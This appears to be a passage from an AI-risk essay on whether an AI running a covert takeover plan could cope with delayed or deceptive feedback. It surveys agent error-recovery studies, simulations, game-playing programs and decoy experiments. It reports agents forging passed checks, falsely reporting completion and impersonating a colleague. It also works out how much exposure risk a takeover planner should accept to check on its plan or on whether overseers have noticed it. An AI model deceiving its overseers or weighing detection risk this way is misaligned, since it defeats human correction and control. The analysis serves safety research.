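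The pole-balancing program, which lost almost nothing at a ten-step delay and about half its score at twenty, may have reached a limit of this kind. In a covert plan, a spreading rumour might behave similarly. If the number of people who have heard it doubles every ten days, a planner that learns of it after a month has eight times as many people to deal with. The comparison is rough, because a rumour eventually runs out of new listeners. Many failures, such as a machine not starting, also do not get worse while the planner waits to hear about them.

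### Blind plans, prepared branches and replanning

A planner can also reduce its need for prediction by choosing a conformant plan, which uses no observations and works whatever the unseen facts are. In the usual example, a bomb is in one of two packages. The planner cannot tell which, but it can make the bomb safe by dunking both packages in water.

A contingent plan includes observations and a prepared branch for each possible result. Pryor and Collins give the example of a driver who will take Western Avenue, or Ashland if Western is blocked. With monitoring and replanning, the driver would set off along Western and look for another route only after finding it blocked.

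A conformant plan uses no observations, so late or false reports can't affect it, but such plans often don't exist. Pryor and Collins note that the actions meant for one situation must not spoil the plan in another, and that the planner must be able to carry out all of them in either situation. Dunking a harmless package does no damage. But if the goal is to have a tossed coin lying heads up, the planner has to look before turning it over, because doing so would spoil the result if the coin had landed heads. The three-state example is similar, since each action is fatal in one of the two states that matter.

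Preparing branches in advance matters most when recovery is difficult. Someone who leaves their umbrella at home because the forecast was sunny can get wet even if they notice the rain at once. A fast-thinking AI would gain little from working out its branches beforehand, because it could do so quickly once it learned it needed them. It would gain more from already having the resources another branch requires, like the umbrella, although obtaining them could increase a covert plan's risk of exposure.

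Pryor and Collins's planning program, Cassandra, separates gathering information from making decisions. Wherever a plan branches, Cassandra adds a decision step. It makes getting the knowledge needed for that decision a goal, and plans for it like any other goal. Getting that knowledge can take several actions. Pryor and Collins describe a drinks machine with two warning lights that come on together only when the machine is faulty. The planner can't determine from one light whether the machine needs a kick, so the plan has to include checking both.

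A plan that only includes the instruction "if the step failed, try something else" is incomplete. The planner still has to find out whether the step failed, and the actions needed to do so take time and may interfere with the rest of the plan. Preparing a branch doesn't make the observation arrive sooner, and until it arrives the planner doesn't know which branch to take.

Cassandra has to plan for every possible outcome, so it slows down as the branches multiply. Ten independent yes-or-no uncertainties can produce 1,024 combinations. Cassandra also needs a complete list of what could go wrong. Replanning, by contrast, can deal with surprises if the planner detects them in time.

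### Observations that cost something

More information is not always worth its price. In *Some Logical Conundrums for Decision-Theoretic Contingency Planning*, Pollock imagines a table with 300 blocks and a button for each. Pressing a button costs $2, and removing a block earns $100. On average, half the blocks are greasy. A press removes a greasy block only 10% of the time, but it always removes a block that isn't greasy. The player has 300 turns to press a button and can pay $1 between turns to see which blocks are left.

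The best plan is to press each button once and never look, because information is worth paying for only if it could change what the planner does. An untouched block has a 55% chance of coming off, while a block that stayed on after one press must be greasy and has only a 10% chance. The player should therefore always try a new block next, whatever a look would reveal. If the player had another 300 turns, one look after the first round would be well worth its price, because about 165 blocks would be gone by then and pressing their buttons again would waste about $330.

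Ryabchenko and Mou (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Action-Triggered Observations*, study a more general case, in which each action has its own probability of revealing the state. Paid observation fits this case if every action is split into two versions, one that includes an observation and earns less reward, and one that does not. Each time the planner observes the state, it chooses a sequence of actions to follow until the next observation. Between observations it runs open-loop, for an average of 20 steps if each action has a 5% chance of revealing the state.

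Researchers tested a learning program on two simulated rivers. In one, the best policy was to keep swimming upstream, and the program learned this faster when observations were rare, because it committed to longer attempts. In the other, the program had to stay near the middle while the current pulled it away, and it scored higher when it could see its position more often. A covert plan made of steady, repetitive work might likewise need few observations, while one that requires constant adjustment to other people would need many.

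The same reasoning applies to probing actions, whose price includes a risk of exposure. Suppose that a planner is about to build on an earlier step. There is a probability q that the step has failed, which would ruin the plan if the planner went ahead. A probe would reveal the truth, but has a probability r of exposing and ending the plan. If the probe finds a failure, the planner can repair it with probability m. Going ahead without checking keeps the plan alive with probability 1 − q. Probing first keeps it alive with probability (1 − r)(1 − q + qm), so the probe is worthwhile if

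r < qm / (1 − q + qm)

If there is a 20% chance that the plan has failed and a 70% chance of repairing a failure, the planner should accept up to a 15% risk of exposure in order to check. If the chance of repair is only 10%, perhaps because the planner checked too late, the acceptable risk drops to 2.4%. A planner that is confident in its plan also has less reason to check. With a 2% chance of failure and a 70% chance of repair, it should accept at most a 1.4% risk.

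The same formula applies to a probe that checks whether people have discovered the plan. Here q is the chance that they already have, and m is the chance that the planner could still save the plan. If people can shut the AI down whenever they like, m is close to zero and the probe is worth almost no risk. It is worth more risk if they are still unsure what they have found.

Ryabchenko and Mou's model also suggests a way to learn a plan's state with less risk of exposure. Some actions both advance the plan and reveal its state. A planner might choose one of these over a slightly more effective action whose result it can't see, and would then need fewer separate probes. However, their model deducts a fixed amount from the reward for looking, whereas exposure of a covert plan can also end all later rewards.

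### An opponent who chooses what the planner sees

In all these models, reports may arrive late, arrive rarely or carry a penalty, but nobody arranges them to mislead the planner. Pryor and Collins assume that only the planner's actions change the world. Chen and colleagues let the length of a delay depend on the state and the action, but their reports arrive in order, and the planner is told when one is missing. Ryabchenko and Mou's planner sees the true state whenever it makes an observation.

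Partially observable MDPs model unreliable reports by giving each state a probability of producing each observation. A planner that knows these probabilities can discount the reports accordingly. But an opponent can change the probabilities, and can do so in response to how the planner uses the reports.

This would undo some of the reassuring results. In a perfectly predictable world, delay does no harm because the planner can reason forward from a true observation. If that observation is false, the planner starts from the wrong place, and its conclusions stay wrong until a true report arrives. In the example with a single important choice, an opponent could ruin the planner's chances by holding back one true report for one step. Missing reports also become harder to interpret, because they may mean a broken link, a failed step or somebody intercepting messages.

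The models are therefore most likely to understate a planner's difficulties once an opponent controls some of the reports it receives. Before that, the main problems may be chance and slow reports, which the models describe fairly well.

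## How often AI agents notice their own failed steps

In the models so far, a planner that receives an accurate report of a failure knows that the step failed. Today's AI agents, which are language models that use software tools to carry out a task over many steps, often don't recognize the failure from such a report. Studies of recorded runs show agents carrying on as though a step had worked, even after seeing evidence that it had not.

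To replan after a failure, a planner has to receive a signal of the failure, recognise what it means, and use it to repair the plan. *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (Wang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of an agent that received a signal but didn't recognise what it meant. The agent tried to run a command it had no permission to run. The computer returned an error, but the agent continued as if the command had worked and issued more commands that depended on it.

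These three abilities multiply. Suppose that a signal of failure arrives with probability r, the planner recognises it with probability s, and it repairs a recognised failure with probability m. If a step has a 70% chance of working and the planner gets one chance to repair it, the step ends up done with probability

0.7 + 0.3 × r × s × m

With r at 1, s at 0.6 and m at 0.2, the imaginary five-step plan succeeds 22% of the time, compared with 17% if the planner never repairs anything. Perfect recognition would raise the success rate only to 25%, because the planner would still fail to fix most of the failures it noticed. Raising m to 0.8 instead would raise the rate to 43%.

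### After the first mistake

For *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable*, Rahman, Kim and colleagues (2026) collected 2,518 runs by agents built on models such as Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3.2. In 565 runs the agent was repairing real software, and in 102 it was analysing biological data. The other 1,851 were computer use, which here means typing commands in a terminal. Software and computer-use runs averaged about 30 steps, and the longest had 200. The researchers published 1,423 of the runs as a test set called TRAVERSE.

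A step counted as a mistake if it committed the agent to something, was wrong on the evidence the agent had at the time, and led away from a solution. Two people independently looked for the first mistake in each run, and a third settled their disagreements. Language models then read the runs to judge whether the agent had noticed the mistake.

Agents made a first mistake in 1,122 runs. They still solved the task in 30.5% of those runs, and they never noticed the mistake in 38.5%. When they did notice, an error message had usually prompted them. They caught the mistake in only about one in seven runs where nothing was visibly broken.

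The judges could credit only what an agent wrote, so they would have missed an agent that noticed a mistake and said nothing. The percentages also leave out 588 failed runs, about 43% of all failures, that had no single decisive mistake. Those runs went wrong gradually, which may be even harder to notice because no one step looks like the cause.

Mistakes clustered. After a correct step, the next step was wrong 3.0% of the time in software work and 5.3% in computer use. After a wrong step, the rates were 40.4% and 58.1%, more than ten times as high in both cases. Some of this increase may arise only because hard tasks produce many wrong steps, whether or not one causes another. But the judges also separated new mistakes from consequences of earlier ones. The share of new mistakes fell from 58% in the first third of a run to 39% in the last third, when most mistakes were consequences of earlier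 ones.

In 83.5% of failed software and computer-use runs (84.1% in another part of the paper), the last step looked correct by itself. This figure describes how a run looks to an observer at the end and doesn't establish what the agent believed. Even so, anyone who checked only the last step would have missed most of the failures. Some agents also faked success by writing placeholder solutions or forging a passed check, most often in open-ended tasks where no automatic test could expose them. A planner that delegated steps to other AI agents could therefore receive false reports of success from them, even if no opponent interfered.

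### When the environment catches the error

The results differed greatly between the two main kinds of work:

| | Software engineering | Computer use |
|---|---|---|
| Solved the task after a first mistake | 72% | 19% |
| Solved it when the agent had noticed the mistake | 76% | 18% |
| Solved it when the agent had not noticed | 76% | 16% |
| Failed runs that ended on a correct-looking step | 70.7% | 87.6% |

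In software work, agents overlooked their mistakes 76% of the time and usually solved the task anyway. Rahman and colleagues attribute this to feedback. A failing test or an error report shows that the program is broken, and a passing test confirms the repair. An agent can keep changing the program until the test passes, without working out which earlier decision was wrong. In computer use, agents usually noticed the mistake but remained stuck, because they had no comparable test to guide or confirm a repair.

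Within each kind of work, noticing made almost no difference to recovery. The overall 72% for software is lower than both figures beneath it, presumably because the judges could assess noticing only in runs that recorded the agent's reasoning. Most of the noticing happened in computer use, where agents rarely recovered anyway, so noticing misleadingly appears to make recovery less likely when the two kinds of work are pooled. Computer use also accounted for about three-quarters of the runs with a mistake, so the overall recovery rate of 30.5% mostly reflects agents working without good tests.

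Nobody gave the same agents the same tasks with and without tests, so the comparison can't prove that feedback caused the difference. Mistakes in software may be easier to reverse. The researchers call the findings on recovery and noticing "directional" because they rest on smaller samples than the rest of the study.

The comparison means that how often an agent misses its own failures is a poor estimate of f, the chance in the retry model that a failed attempt passes for a success. If f were 0.76, the five-step plan would succeed at most 24% of the time. Software agents did much better than this suggests because tests caught failures they overlooked. An estimate of f should therefore count only the failures that neither the agent nor its surroundings catch.

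### Evidence that nobody acted on

Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, studied what agents do with evidence of their errors. In one run, an agent in a simulated software company had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where some code was located. The agent renamed its own chat account "Alex Turner" and sent the question to somebody else. It then reported for the remaining 81 turns that it was waiting for a reply, although two of its observations had contained evidence of what went wrong.

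Their main sample was 95 failed runs by systems in which several agents work together, mostly to answer questions. In the 88 runs where they could measure the gap between the original fault and its symptom, the fault entered at a median of 18% of the way through, and the median gap was 67% of the run. The gap was this long partly because they placed the symptom at the wrong final output or the end of the run, so an early fault that lasted had to produce a long gap. Many of the runs were also short, and the median gap was only 5.5 steps.

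The signals often came much sooner than the symptom. In 68 of the 95 runs (72%), something in the record contradicted the error before the run failed, and in 32 of those the contrary evidence was there when the fault entered. Agents responded to it as follows:

- in 41 runs, an agent had the evidence in its input and never mentioned it
- in 19 runs, an agent acknowledged the evidence and continued unchanged
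- in seven runs, an agent acted on it

In 60 of the 68 runs (88%), the 41 and the 19 combined, no agent acted on the evidence. In one of the 19, an agent assigned to check some results noted that the distances to a list of gyms were "simulated" but still reported the gyms as verified. These systems often failed to recognise or act on evidence they already had, so slow feedback was often not the problem.

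The agents also replanned poorly. They responded to a problem in 34 runs but never fully removed the error. Typically they changed their next action but kept the false belief behind the problem, so the same loop returned in another form. Restoring the agent's state to just before the fault would have been enough in 35 runs. In 56 others, the fault lay in the plan, the task description or the stopping rule, so the restored agent would have repeated it.

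These results can't show how often replanning works, because the sample contains only failures and so excludes any run in which an agent noticed an error, repaired it and succeeded. Some of the agents also lost any chance to recover. In more than half of the runs by one system, Magentic-One, a content filter caused a crash that ended the work, and the surrounding software, rather than an agent, supplied the final answer.

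Claude, a language model, annotated the runs, with one copy reading each run. Wang and colleagues report no check of its labels against human readings under the same rules, but they did compare the step it chose as the origin with the step that earlier human annotators had marked as decisive. The two steps were at most one apart in 59% of runs, and when they differed, Claude's was usually earlier. The systems are also older than those in the other studies, and newer agents may make better use of what they see.

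### Quick errors and lasting ones

In *When to Intervene?*, Duan, Jia and colleagues (2026) found that agents recovered much more often. They examined 1,259 successful and failed runs on web and desktop tasks, and counted every error from its first appearance. Agents recovered without help from 725 of 1,403 errors, or 52%. The median recovery took two steps on desktop tasks and three on web tasks. When an agent visibly recognised an error, it usually did so about one step after making it. In 172 recoveries, the agent never visibly recognised an error.

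Recovering from an error also helped agents recover from later errors of the same type. They recovered from 76% of those, but from only 48% of later errors of other types. The 76% may partly reflect that some types are easy to fix.

Fixing only some errors did little to help agents complete a task. Agents completed 60% of tasks when they recovered from every error, 18% when they recovered from some, and 21% when they recovered from none. Most of these tasks evidently needed every step to succeed, since one remaining error often spoiled the result.

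In *CUA-Recovery*, Hu, Li and colleagues (2026) traced each of 619 failed runs on long desktop tasks to the earliest decisive action that the agent had not undone. The runs came from six agents, including GPT 5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Kimi-K3. The error became evident a median of 17 steps later. Of the errors that became evident at all, 60% did so only at the final step. In one run, a user asked Kimi-K3 to place his usual restaurant order. Kimi-K3 failed to open the order history at step 3, built on that mistake, and falsely reported completion at step 43.

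The researchers then returned each agent to its own failed run, at a point between zero and 25 steps after the mistake, without telling it that anything was wrong. Opus 4.8 recognised the error in at most 44% of cases at any of these points, and no other agent reached 33%. GPT 5.5 recovered most often, but even with three tries per case it completed at most 25.5% of the tasks. Averaged over the six agents, the success rate was 15.6% in runs where the agent recognised the error and 12.2% in runs where it did not. Agents often identified a problem but left the affected files unchanged or repaired only some of the consequences.

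The two studies are compatible because they selected errors differently. Duan and colleagues counted many errors that agents could fix quickly, such as typing a city into the wrong box, which shows up in the next screenshot. Hu and colleagues left out every error that the agent had undone, so their cases are harder by design. Together, the studies suggest that agents are fairly good at repairing errors that show up quickly and rarely repair errors that stay hidden. Because of the difference in selection, the studies cannot show how much of this gap comes from the delay itself.

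A late discovery can also be harder to use. Between 20 and 25 steps after the mistake, GPT 5.5's recognition rate rose from 16.2% to 21.0%, while its completion rate fell from 25.5% to 18.9%. For Opus 4.8, recognition rose from 18.8% to 27.3% and completion fell from 7.7% to zero. The trend is uncertain because there were far fewer cases at the later points. Hu and colleagues suggest that by 25 steps the consequences had become easier to see, but the screenshot of the original mistake had dropped out of the 20 that the agent could still view. An agent with better records might not have this difficulty, but a covert planner that kept full records would risk other people finding them.

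### Forecasting one's own success

An agent that can't observe whether a step worked may have to rely on its own estimate. If it is overconfident, it will skip checks that would have been worth the risk.

*Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (2025) reports that models overestimated their chances of success on programming tasks. The researchers also asked for new estimates at each stage of longer software tasks. As they worked, most OpenAI models became modestly better at telling future successes from future failures, while Claude models became worse at it and more overconfident. Newer models from both companies may not differ in this way, but the results show that an agent can gain experience of a task without becoming a better judge of its progress.

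*Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (2026) compares estimates of the chance of success made before any work with estimates made after seeing a proposed solution. The later estimates matched actual success rates less closely. Seeing finished work can apparently make a model too confident that the work is sound. If a covert planner had the same weakness, it would be most confident in a step just after carrying it out, when it had to decide whether to check it.

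Training can reduce this overconfidence. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) describes a method that rewards an agent for giving a realistic estimate, at each step, of the chance that the whole attempt will succeed. In the simulated environment ALFWorld, the average gap between stated confidence and actual success fell from 42 percentage points to under 12, and the agent did no worse at the tasks. The trained agent could tell from its first step which tasks it was likely to fail, but it was much less able to tell a good attempt from a bad one at the same task.

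Replanning depends mainly on the weaker of these two skills, recognizing that a particular attempt has failed. A planner that knows a type of step is difficult can choose another plan at the outset or prepare a backup attempt, but it can't use that knowledge alone to determine whether the attempt it just made failed.

### Training agents to notice and repair

Agents can also learn to notice errors after making them. Hu and colleagues trained an open model, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, on 8,577 records of agents making a mistake, continuing for some time, and later repairing it. The share of inherited errors it recognised rose from 19.9% to 35.2%. A similar amount of training on successful runs raised it only to 23.6%, so most of the gain came from seeing repairs. Full recovery improved less, with task completion rising from 1.2% to 4.7% when the model took over immediately after the mistake. When it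 took over 20 or more steps later, it completed no tasks, both before and after this training.

In *ReflectPO*, Li and Cai (2026) trained a smaller model, Qwen3-8B, which initially corrected all of its errors in only 14% of the runs where it made any. They found points where runs had looped, or where two attempts at the same task had diverged, and trained the model on new continuations from there. They report that it became better at recognising and recovering from its own errors.

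A separate model can also look for the errors. Rahman and colleagues asked six leading models to read failed runs and name the step where each first went wrong. The best score was 26.8% on software runs and 32.3% on computer-use runs. The models were better at judging whether a run had failed at all, but they still missed failures and raised false alarms. On software runs, GPT-5.5 caught 82% of the failures, but about two in five of its alarms were false, while Claude Opus 4.6 missed 68% of the failures. A planner using such checkers would be worse at finding the step to repair than at detecting that its plan had failed.

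The researchers then trained Scout, a model with 4 billion parameters, on 1,904 labelled runs. They report that it finds first mistakes better than the much larger models. Using Scout to choose the most promising of several finished attempts at each task raised the success rate from 81.8% to 90.2% on Terminal-Bench, a set of computer-use tasks, and from 75.6% to 78.0% on a set of software tasks. The rate also rose from 50.1% to 53.2% in biological data analysis, which Scout wasn't trained on. A planner therefore wouldn't need a very large model for useful checks, at least on tasks like these.

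However, choosing among finished attempts is easier than repairing a plan. Scout compared several complete runs, each started from a clean copy of the same environment, and the failed ones wasted only computing time. A covert planner could use a checker to pick the best of several simulated rehearsals, but it would still need to notice if the real attempt went differently.

*AgentRewind* (Zhuang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested software that saves an agent's memory and working files as it goes, so that an agent that gets stuck can return to an earlier point with notes on what it tried. The agents also received honest feedback naming the first requirement they had not met. Agents that continued from the damaged state were the first to stop making progress, while those that could rewind had the highest success rates. But rewinding restores only the files in the agent's workspace. It can't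 undo a network request or a change to somebody else's system, and many steps of a covert plan would have such effects.

### From ordinary tasks to covert plans

The agents in these studies had ordinary tasks and no reason to hide what they were doing, and nobody was trying to deceive them, which should make failures easier to notice than in a covert plan. Other experiments, including SMB Bench and ASIWorld, come closer to a contest with delays or opponents. Agents in real incidents have also misjudged how much progress they had made.

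Other features of the evidence make agents look worse than they are. Wang and colleagues used only failed runs, as did Hu and colleagues, and none of the studies tested the strongest models available by late 2026. Agents are improving. Duan and colleagues compared three models on desktop tasks where all three had made errors. Claude 3.7 Sonnet recovered from 43.8% of its errors, and the later Claude Sonnet 4.5 recovered from 64.4%.

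Agents that solve more tasks don't necessarily recognise a larger share of their own errors. Kimi-K3 solved 66.9% of a set of desktop tasks from a clean start but recognised at most 18.5% of the errors in its own failed runs. OpenCUA-72B solved 5.1% of the same tasks and recognised between 14% and 26% of its errors. This may be because a stronger model's remaining errors are harder to spot, which Iyengar's results also suggest.

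An AI capable of attempting a takeover would probably recognise and repair failures much better than any of these agents, and the training results are some evidence for this. But it would have less control over whether it received any sign of a failure. The software agents recovered so often because people had built tests and error messages that exposed mistakes the agents overlooked. An AI planning covertly would have to find or build similar checks without drawing attention to them.

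## Experiments with delayed consequences, hidden opponents and false information

In the studies of agents' errors, nobody was working against the agent, and most tasks were short. An AI carrying out a covert plan might work for weeks among people who react to its actions, hide things from it or mislead it. Researchers have studied these difficulties separately, using AI agents that run a simulated business, programs that play games with hidden pieces, and human professionals who attack a computer network full of decoys.

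### A business where mistakes show up weeks later

*Measuring and Teaching Language Model Agents to Act on Delayed Consequences* (Bansal, Schilbe and Barnes, 2026) describes SMB Bench, a simulation in which a language model manages a fruit and vegetable wholesaler's buying for 90 days. Each morning the model starts a new conversation, with only the company's records and its own notebook carried over from earlier days. It orders from suppliers, and the simulator then runs the day's sales to walk-in shoppers and to six restaurants and caterers.

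Some mistakes in this business are hard to see. The records don't include sales lost to empty shelves, so demand looks lower than it is. In two-thirds of the tasks, a restaurant that receives less than it ordered also orders less in later weeks, and after three weeks of deliveries that fall 10% short, the model can lose two-thirds of that restaurant's business. The model can prevent this by switching on shortfall cover, which buys the missing goods locally at about two and a half times the wholesale price. The first day looks the same in every version of the task, so the model can't tell at the start whether customers will react to short deliveries.

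The researchers scored 859 runs by 16 frontier models and compared them with three ordinary programs.

| Buyer | Average profit over 90 days |
|---|---|
| Program that knows the future | $16,923 |
| Scripted expert | $10,795 |
| GPT-6 Astra, the best model | $7,749 |
| Fixed buying rule | $6,412 |
| GPT-6 Luna, the worst model | −$8,667 |

Only three models beat the fixed rule on average. The rule responds to recent sales and current stock, but it involves no note-taking and never changes.

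Bansal and colleagues then examined nine of the models more closely. In 69 of the 323 quarters where customers reacted to short deliveries (21.4%), the models wrote down the link between falling orders and their own shortfalls. In 12 (3.7%), they also extended cover to all six customers within three days of writing it down. Grok 4.7 wrote down the link in 26 quarters but never extended cover to all six customers that quickly, while orders from its unprotected customers fell by more than 80%.

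The models did better than the 3.7% figure suggests. Some switched on cover early, so they had few shortfalls to explain. By day 14, Gemini 4 Argon had covered all its customers' products and GPT-6 Astra had covered 93.5%. Models may also have acted for reasons they never wrote down.

A comparison with normal quarters avoids some of these problems and also shows little sign of learning. Claude Fable 5.1 raised its cover by 13 percentage points after day 14 when customers reacted to shortfalls, but by 26 points when they did not. Across the nine models, the average rise was only 1.5 points larger in the quarters where customers reacted and cover therefore mattered more, and the researchers could not rule out chance for any single model.

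The models also failed to act on simpler conclusions. In 107 of 136 cases where a model had written a demand forecast, it stocked less than 60% of that amount. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol raised their orders in only eight of 50 cases where their own notes indicated that they should. When the researchers replayed those episodes with the increased orders, the value of the quarter rose by 1.3% to 2.7% of sales.

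One run by Gemini 4 Argon shows how an agent can learn from late effects. On day 2 it covered two customers and left four uncovered. By day 10 the four uncovered customers had cut their orders by roughly half while the other two had not, so it covered the four that morning. Because it had initially covered only some customers, it could distinguish the effect of its own shortfalls from a general fall in demand. On day 33 of another run, Claude Opus 5.5 blamed falling orders on outside demand, and it did not switch on cover until day 71.

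In one run, Grok 4.7 decided to leave cover off until it saw evidence that shortfalls reduced orders. Orders from its unprotected customers eventually fell to between 11% and 20% of their normal level, but on the last day Grok 4.7 still listed the question as open in its notes. The policy would have been expensive even if Grok 4.7 had read the evidence correctly, because it required losing some of the orders Grok 4.7 was trying to keep before turning cover on.

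### Precautions taken before any evidence arrives

The scripted expert avoided this problem by covering every customer from the first day, so it didn't have to detect the delayed effect to prevent it. It also combined orders to save on delivery fees and kept larger stocks, so covering every customer explains only part of its lead.

Precautions can be expensive when nothing goes wrong. The researchers told an open model, Qwen3.8-27B, to cover everyone from the first day and to limit its stock. In one simulated business, these instructions raised profit by $10,616 in quarters where customers reacted to shortfalls but lowered it by $9,346 in normal quarters. The expert's rules came from the practices of real wholesalers, who had presumably learned them from years of feedback. An AI attempting the first covert takeover would have no such practices to copy, and its precautions might attract attention.

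Training can make an agent stick to its precautions. The researchers restored old runs to a morning between days 60 and 85, let Qwen3.8-27B continue from there, and rewarded it when it beat the original result. On a business it had not seen before, the trained model switched cover off an average of once per quarter, compared with 5.8 times for the untrained model. Quarters with losses above $10,000 fell from three in 12 to one. The model's recognition of the effects of empty shelves stayed at about 85%, so the training mainly improved how it acted on its conclusions. Average profit rose by $1,489, but the standard error was $1,133, so the gain may be due to chance.

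All these results come from one simulated trade. The researchers also chose tasks in which delayed effects did measurable damage, and discarded most of the other candidates. The results show how models cope when delay matters, but not how often it matters in ordinary business.

### Errors that announce themselves

Agents do better when feedback shows them they have made an error. In *ASIWorld*, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026) put 14 agents into a shared survival game for seven hours. Each agent used a different language model with the same supporting software. Their characters had to find food, make equipment and explore dungeons, and could build shelters.

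Nearly all the agents eventually recovered from errors that the game reported. Every agent whose character starved found food, and every agent that tried to build on unsuitable ground eventually found a valid site, but the agent using MiMo-V2.6-Pro received 468 rejections before it found one. The rejections did it little harm in a game, but repeated failures could ruin a covert plan. If each attempt carried a 0.1% risk of discovery, 468 attempts would carry a 37% risk.

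The agents struggled more when no error message prompted them. Twelve of the 14 filled at most two of their five equipment slots, and only four got past the first floor of a dungeon. Five agents finished all 37 pieces of a shelter, but two of these, using Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, moved on without fitting a lock to the door. The lock needed only two pieces of wood and one of stone, and its instructions were on the same page as those for the shelter. Lin and colleagues suggest that the agents took a count of 37 out of 37 to mean that the job was finished. An agent that did so had in effect received a false success report, even though the count was accurate.

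This evidence is weaker than the SMB Bench results because it comes from a single run. The agents also chose their own goals after some introductory tasks, so an agent that left its door unlocked may not have been trying to keep it locked.

An explicit error message doesn't guarantee recovery either. In SMB Bench, a model that tried to save too much text to its notebook at once received an error message with instructions to split the text. Gemini 4 Argon recovered on the same day from only 44% of 1,949 such errors, while every other model recovered from at least 91%. In 15 of its 54 runs, Gemini 4 Argon went at least 40 consecutive days without saving a note.

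### Superhuman play against hidden pieces

Games provide the strongest evidence that an AI can plan well without seeing everything. In fog-of-war chess, players see little beyond their own pieces and the squares those pieces can move to. They win by capturing the enemy king, and they get no warning when their own king is under attack. The number of positions consistent with what a player has seen can grow from hundreds to millions within a few moves and then shrink again.

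*General search techniques without common knowledge for imperfect-information games* (Zhang and Sandholm, 2025) describes Obscuro, which beat the top-ranked human player by 16 games to four and won 97 of 100 games against weaker players.

Obscuro keeps a list of every position that could be the real one and picks up to a few hundred at random. It then looks for an approximate equilibrium, a pair of strategies in which neither side could gain much by changing only its own. It explores further moves and recalculates until time runs out, and sometimes chooses at random among its best moves so that the opponent can't predict it. Because Obscuro accounts for what the opponent may believe, it can also bluff.

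Stratego has more hidden information. Each player secretly arranges 40 pieces in one of more than 10³³ possible ways, and the opponent can see where the pieces stand but not what they are. When two pieces meet, both players learn what they are, and at least one piece leaves the board.

*Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information* (Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues, 2025) describes Ataraxos, a Stratego program trained for a few thousand dollars. It beat Pim Niemeijer, the most decorated player in the game's history, with 15 wins, four draws and one loss. Niemeijer had three weeks to look for weaknesses and knew that Ataraxos would not adapt to him between games. Versions of the program also beat three former world champions at Barrage Stratego, a shorter variant that requires more bluffing.

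These results count against any general claim that planners need to see their opponents clearly, and support the view that a capable AI could prepare much of its strategy in advance. Ataraxos used what it observed during each game, but it didn't need feedback from earlier games against Niemeijer to beat him again.

Late feedback didn't prevent learning either. Straka, Lisý and Schmid (2026), in *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*, trained a program on a real-time strategy game with a partly hidden map. The only reward was for winning or losing at the end, so the program got no direct feedback on which earlier moves had been mistakes. After seven days of self-play on four processors, it beat the two strongest human players, 189 games to 67 and 32 to 18.

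### What the game programs had

All three programs had exact rules. Ataraxos and the Generals.io program also played huge numbers of practice games, each with a clear result. Stratego's pieces are hidden only from the players, so after every practice game the researchers could show Ataraxos what each piece had been. Ataraxos learned from this to guess an opponent's pieces from their behaviour.

Obscuro had a different advantage, since it relied on calculation during the game and used Stockfish 14, a very strong program for ordinary chess, to evaluate positions. The researchers also tested a version that evaluated positions only by counting pieces and visible squares. The full version scored 82% against this simpler one, which still narrowly beat the previous best program.

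Doubling Obscuro's thinking time helped less when it already had more time. It scored 56.4% with an eighth of a second per move against a copy that had half as long, but only 52.3% with 16 seconds per move against a copy that had eight. Ordinary chess programs show similar diminishing returns, so hidden information may not be the cause.

The programs also never received false reports, though their opponents could mislead them in other ways. In fog-of-war chess, a player gets a new view of the board after every move, and the opponent can't alter that view. A Stratego player can move a weak piece as if it were strong, but can't hide its rank once it meets an enemy piece.

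Losing a game also did the programs no lasting harm. An 80% score against the world's best player is superhuman, but a plan that required winning five such games in a row would succeed only 33% of the time. At Obscuro's 97% success rate against weaker players, the same plan would succeed 86% of the time. When every step of a plan must succeed, even a superhuman planner's odds depend heavily on how strong its opponents are.

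Sokota and colleagues limit their conclusion to problems for which people can build fast, accurate simulators. A pessimist can reply that a superintelligent AI might build a good simulation of its overseers, but the AI would need a way to check it, and the checks might be slow or risk exposure. A Stratego program doesn't need such checks because its simulator uses the same rules as the real game.

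### Decoys on a computer network

*The Tularosa Study*, by Ferguson-Walter, Shade and colleagues, describes a two-day experiment with people whose opponents had planted false information. The participants were more than 130 red teamers, security professionals who attack networks to find their weaknesses. Each worked alone on a copy of the same simulated company network, which had 50 real machines. Some copies also had 50 decoys, which responded to basic inspection much as real machines did. Every attempt to break into a decoy failed.

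The researchers also varied what they told the testers. On the first day, one of the four groups had neither decoys nor a warning, one had only a warning that there might be deception, one had only decoys, and one had both.

Ferguson-Walter, Major and colleagues (2021), in *Examining the Efficacy of Decoy-based and Psychological Cyber Deception*, analysed data from 123 of the 139 testers who took part. The table shows the average number of successful attacks that testers in each group reported.

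| | No warning | Warning |
|---|---|---|
| No decoys | 8.4 | 4.8 |
| Decoys | 2.3 | 1.9 |

The decoys clearly reduced success, although the paper's combined average of 1.4 for the two decoy groups doesn't fit the separate figures. Testers with decoys also attacked fewer real machines, 23 on average compared with 32. A warning without decoys had no statistically significant effect on performance.

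Testers who received both decoys and a warning generally made the least progress. They selected more decoys for attack than the group with decoys alone, and set off their first decoy alert after 12 minutes on average, compared with 21. The researchers think many of them went looking for the deception, and one tester said, "I think I wasted a lot of time looking for the deception". Only 11 of the 30 warned testers tried to log in to a decoy, compared with 22 of the 30 who had decoys and no warning. The researchers read this as another sign that the warned group had made less progress. They found no evidence that the warning had helped testers avoid decoys, because both groups kept setting off decoy alerts throughout the exercise.

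The dissertation *Exploratory Data Analysis of Defensive Cyber Deception Experimentation* reanalysed the network traffic, which also suggests that decoys work better when attackers know about them, and that the effect lasts. *The Moonraker Study* (2020), a separate controlled experiment, found that deceptive defences on individual machines stopped people from completing a data theft task and left them more confused and surprised.

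### Failures with a misleading cause

Attacks on the Tularosa decoys failed, and the testers could see that they had failed. The reason was harder to identify, because attacks on real machines also fail for many ordinary reasons. In the retry model, such decoys would lower the chance that an attempt works without changing f, the chance that a failure is mistaken for a success.

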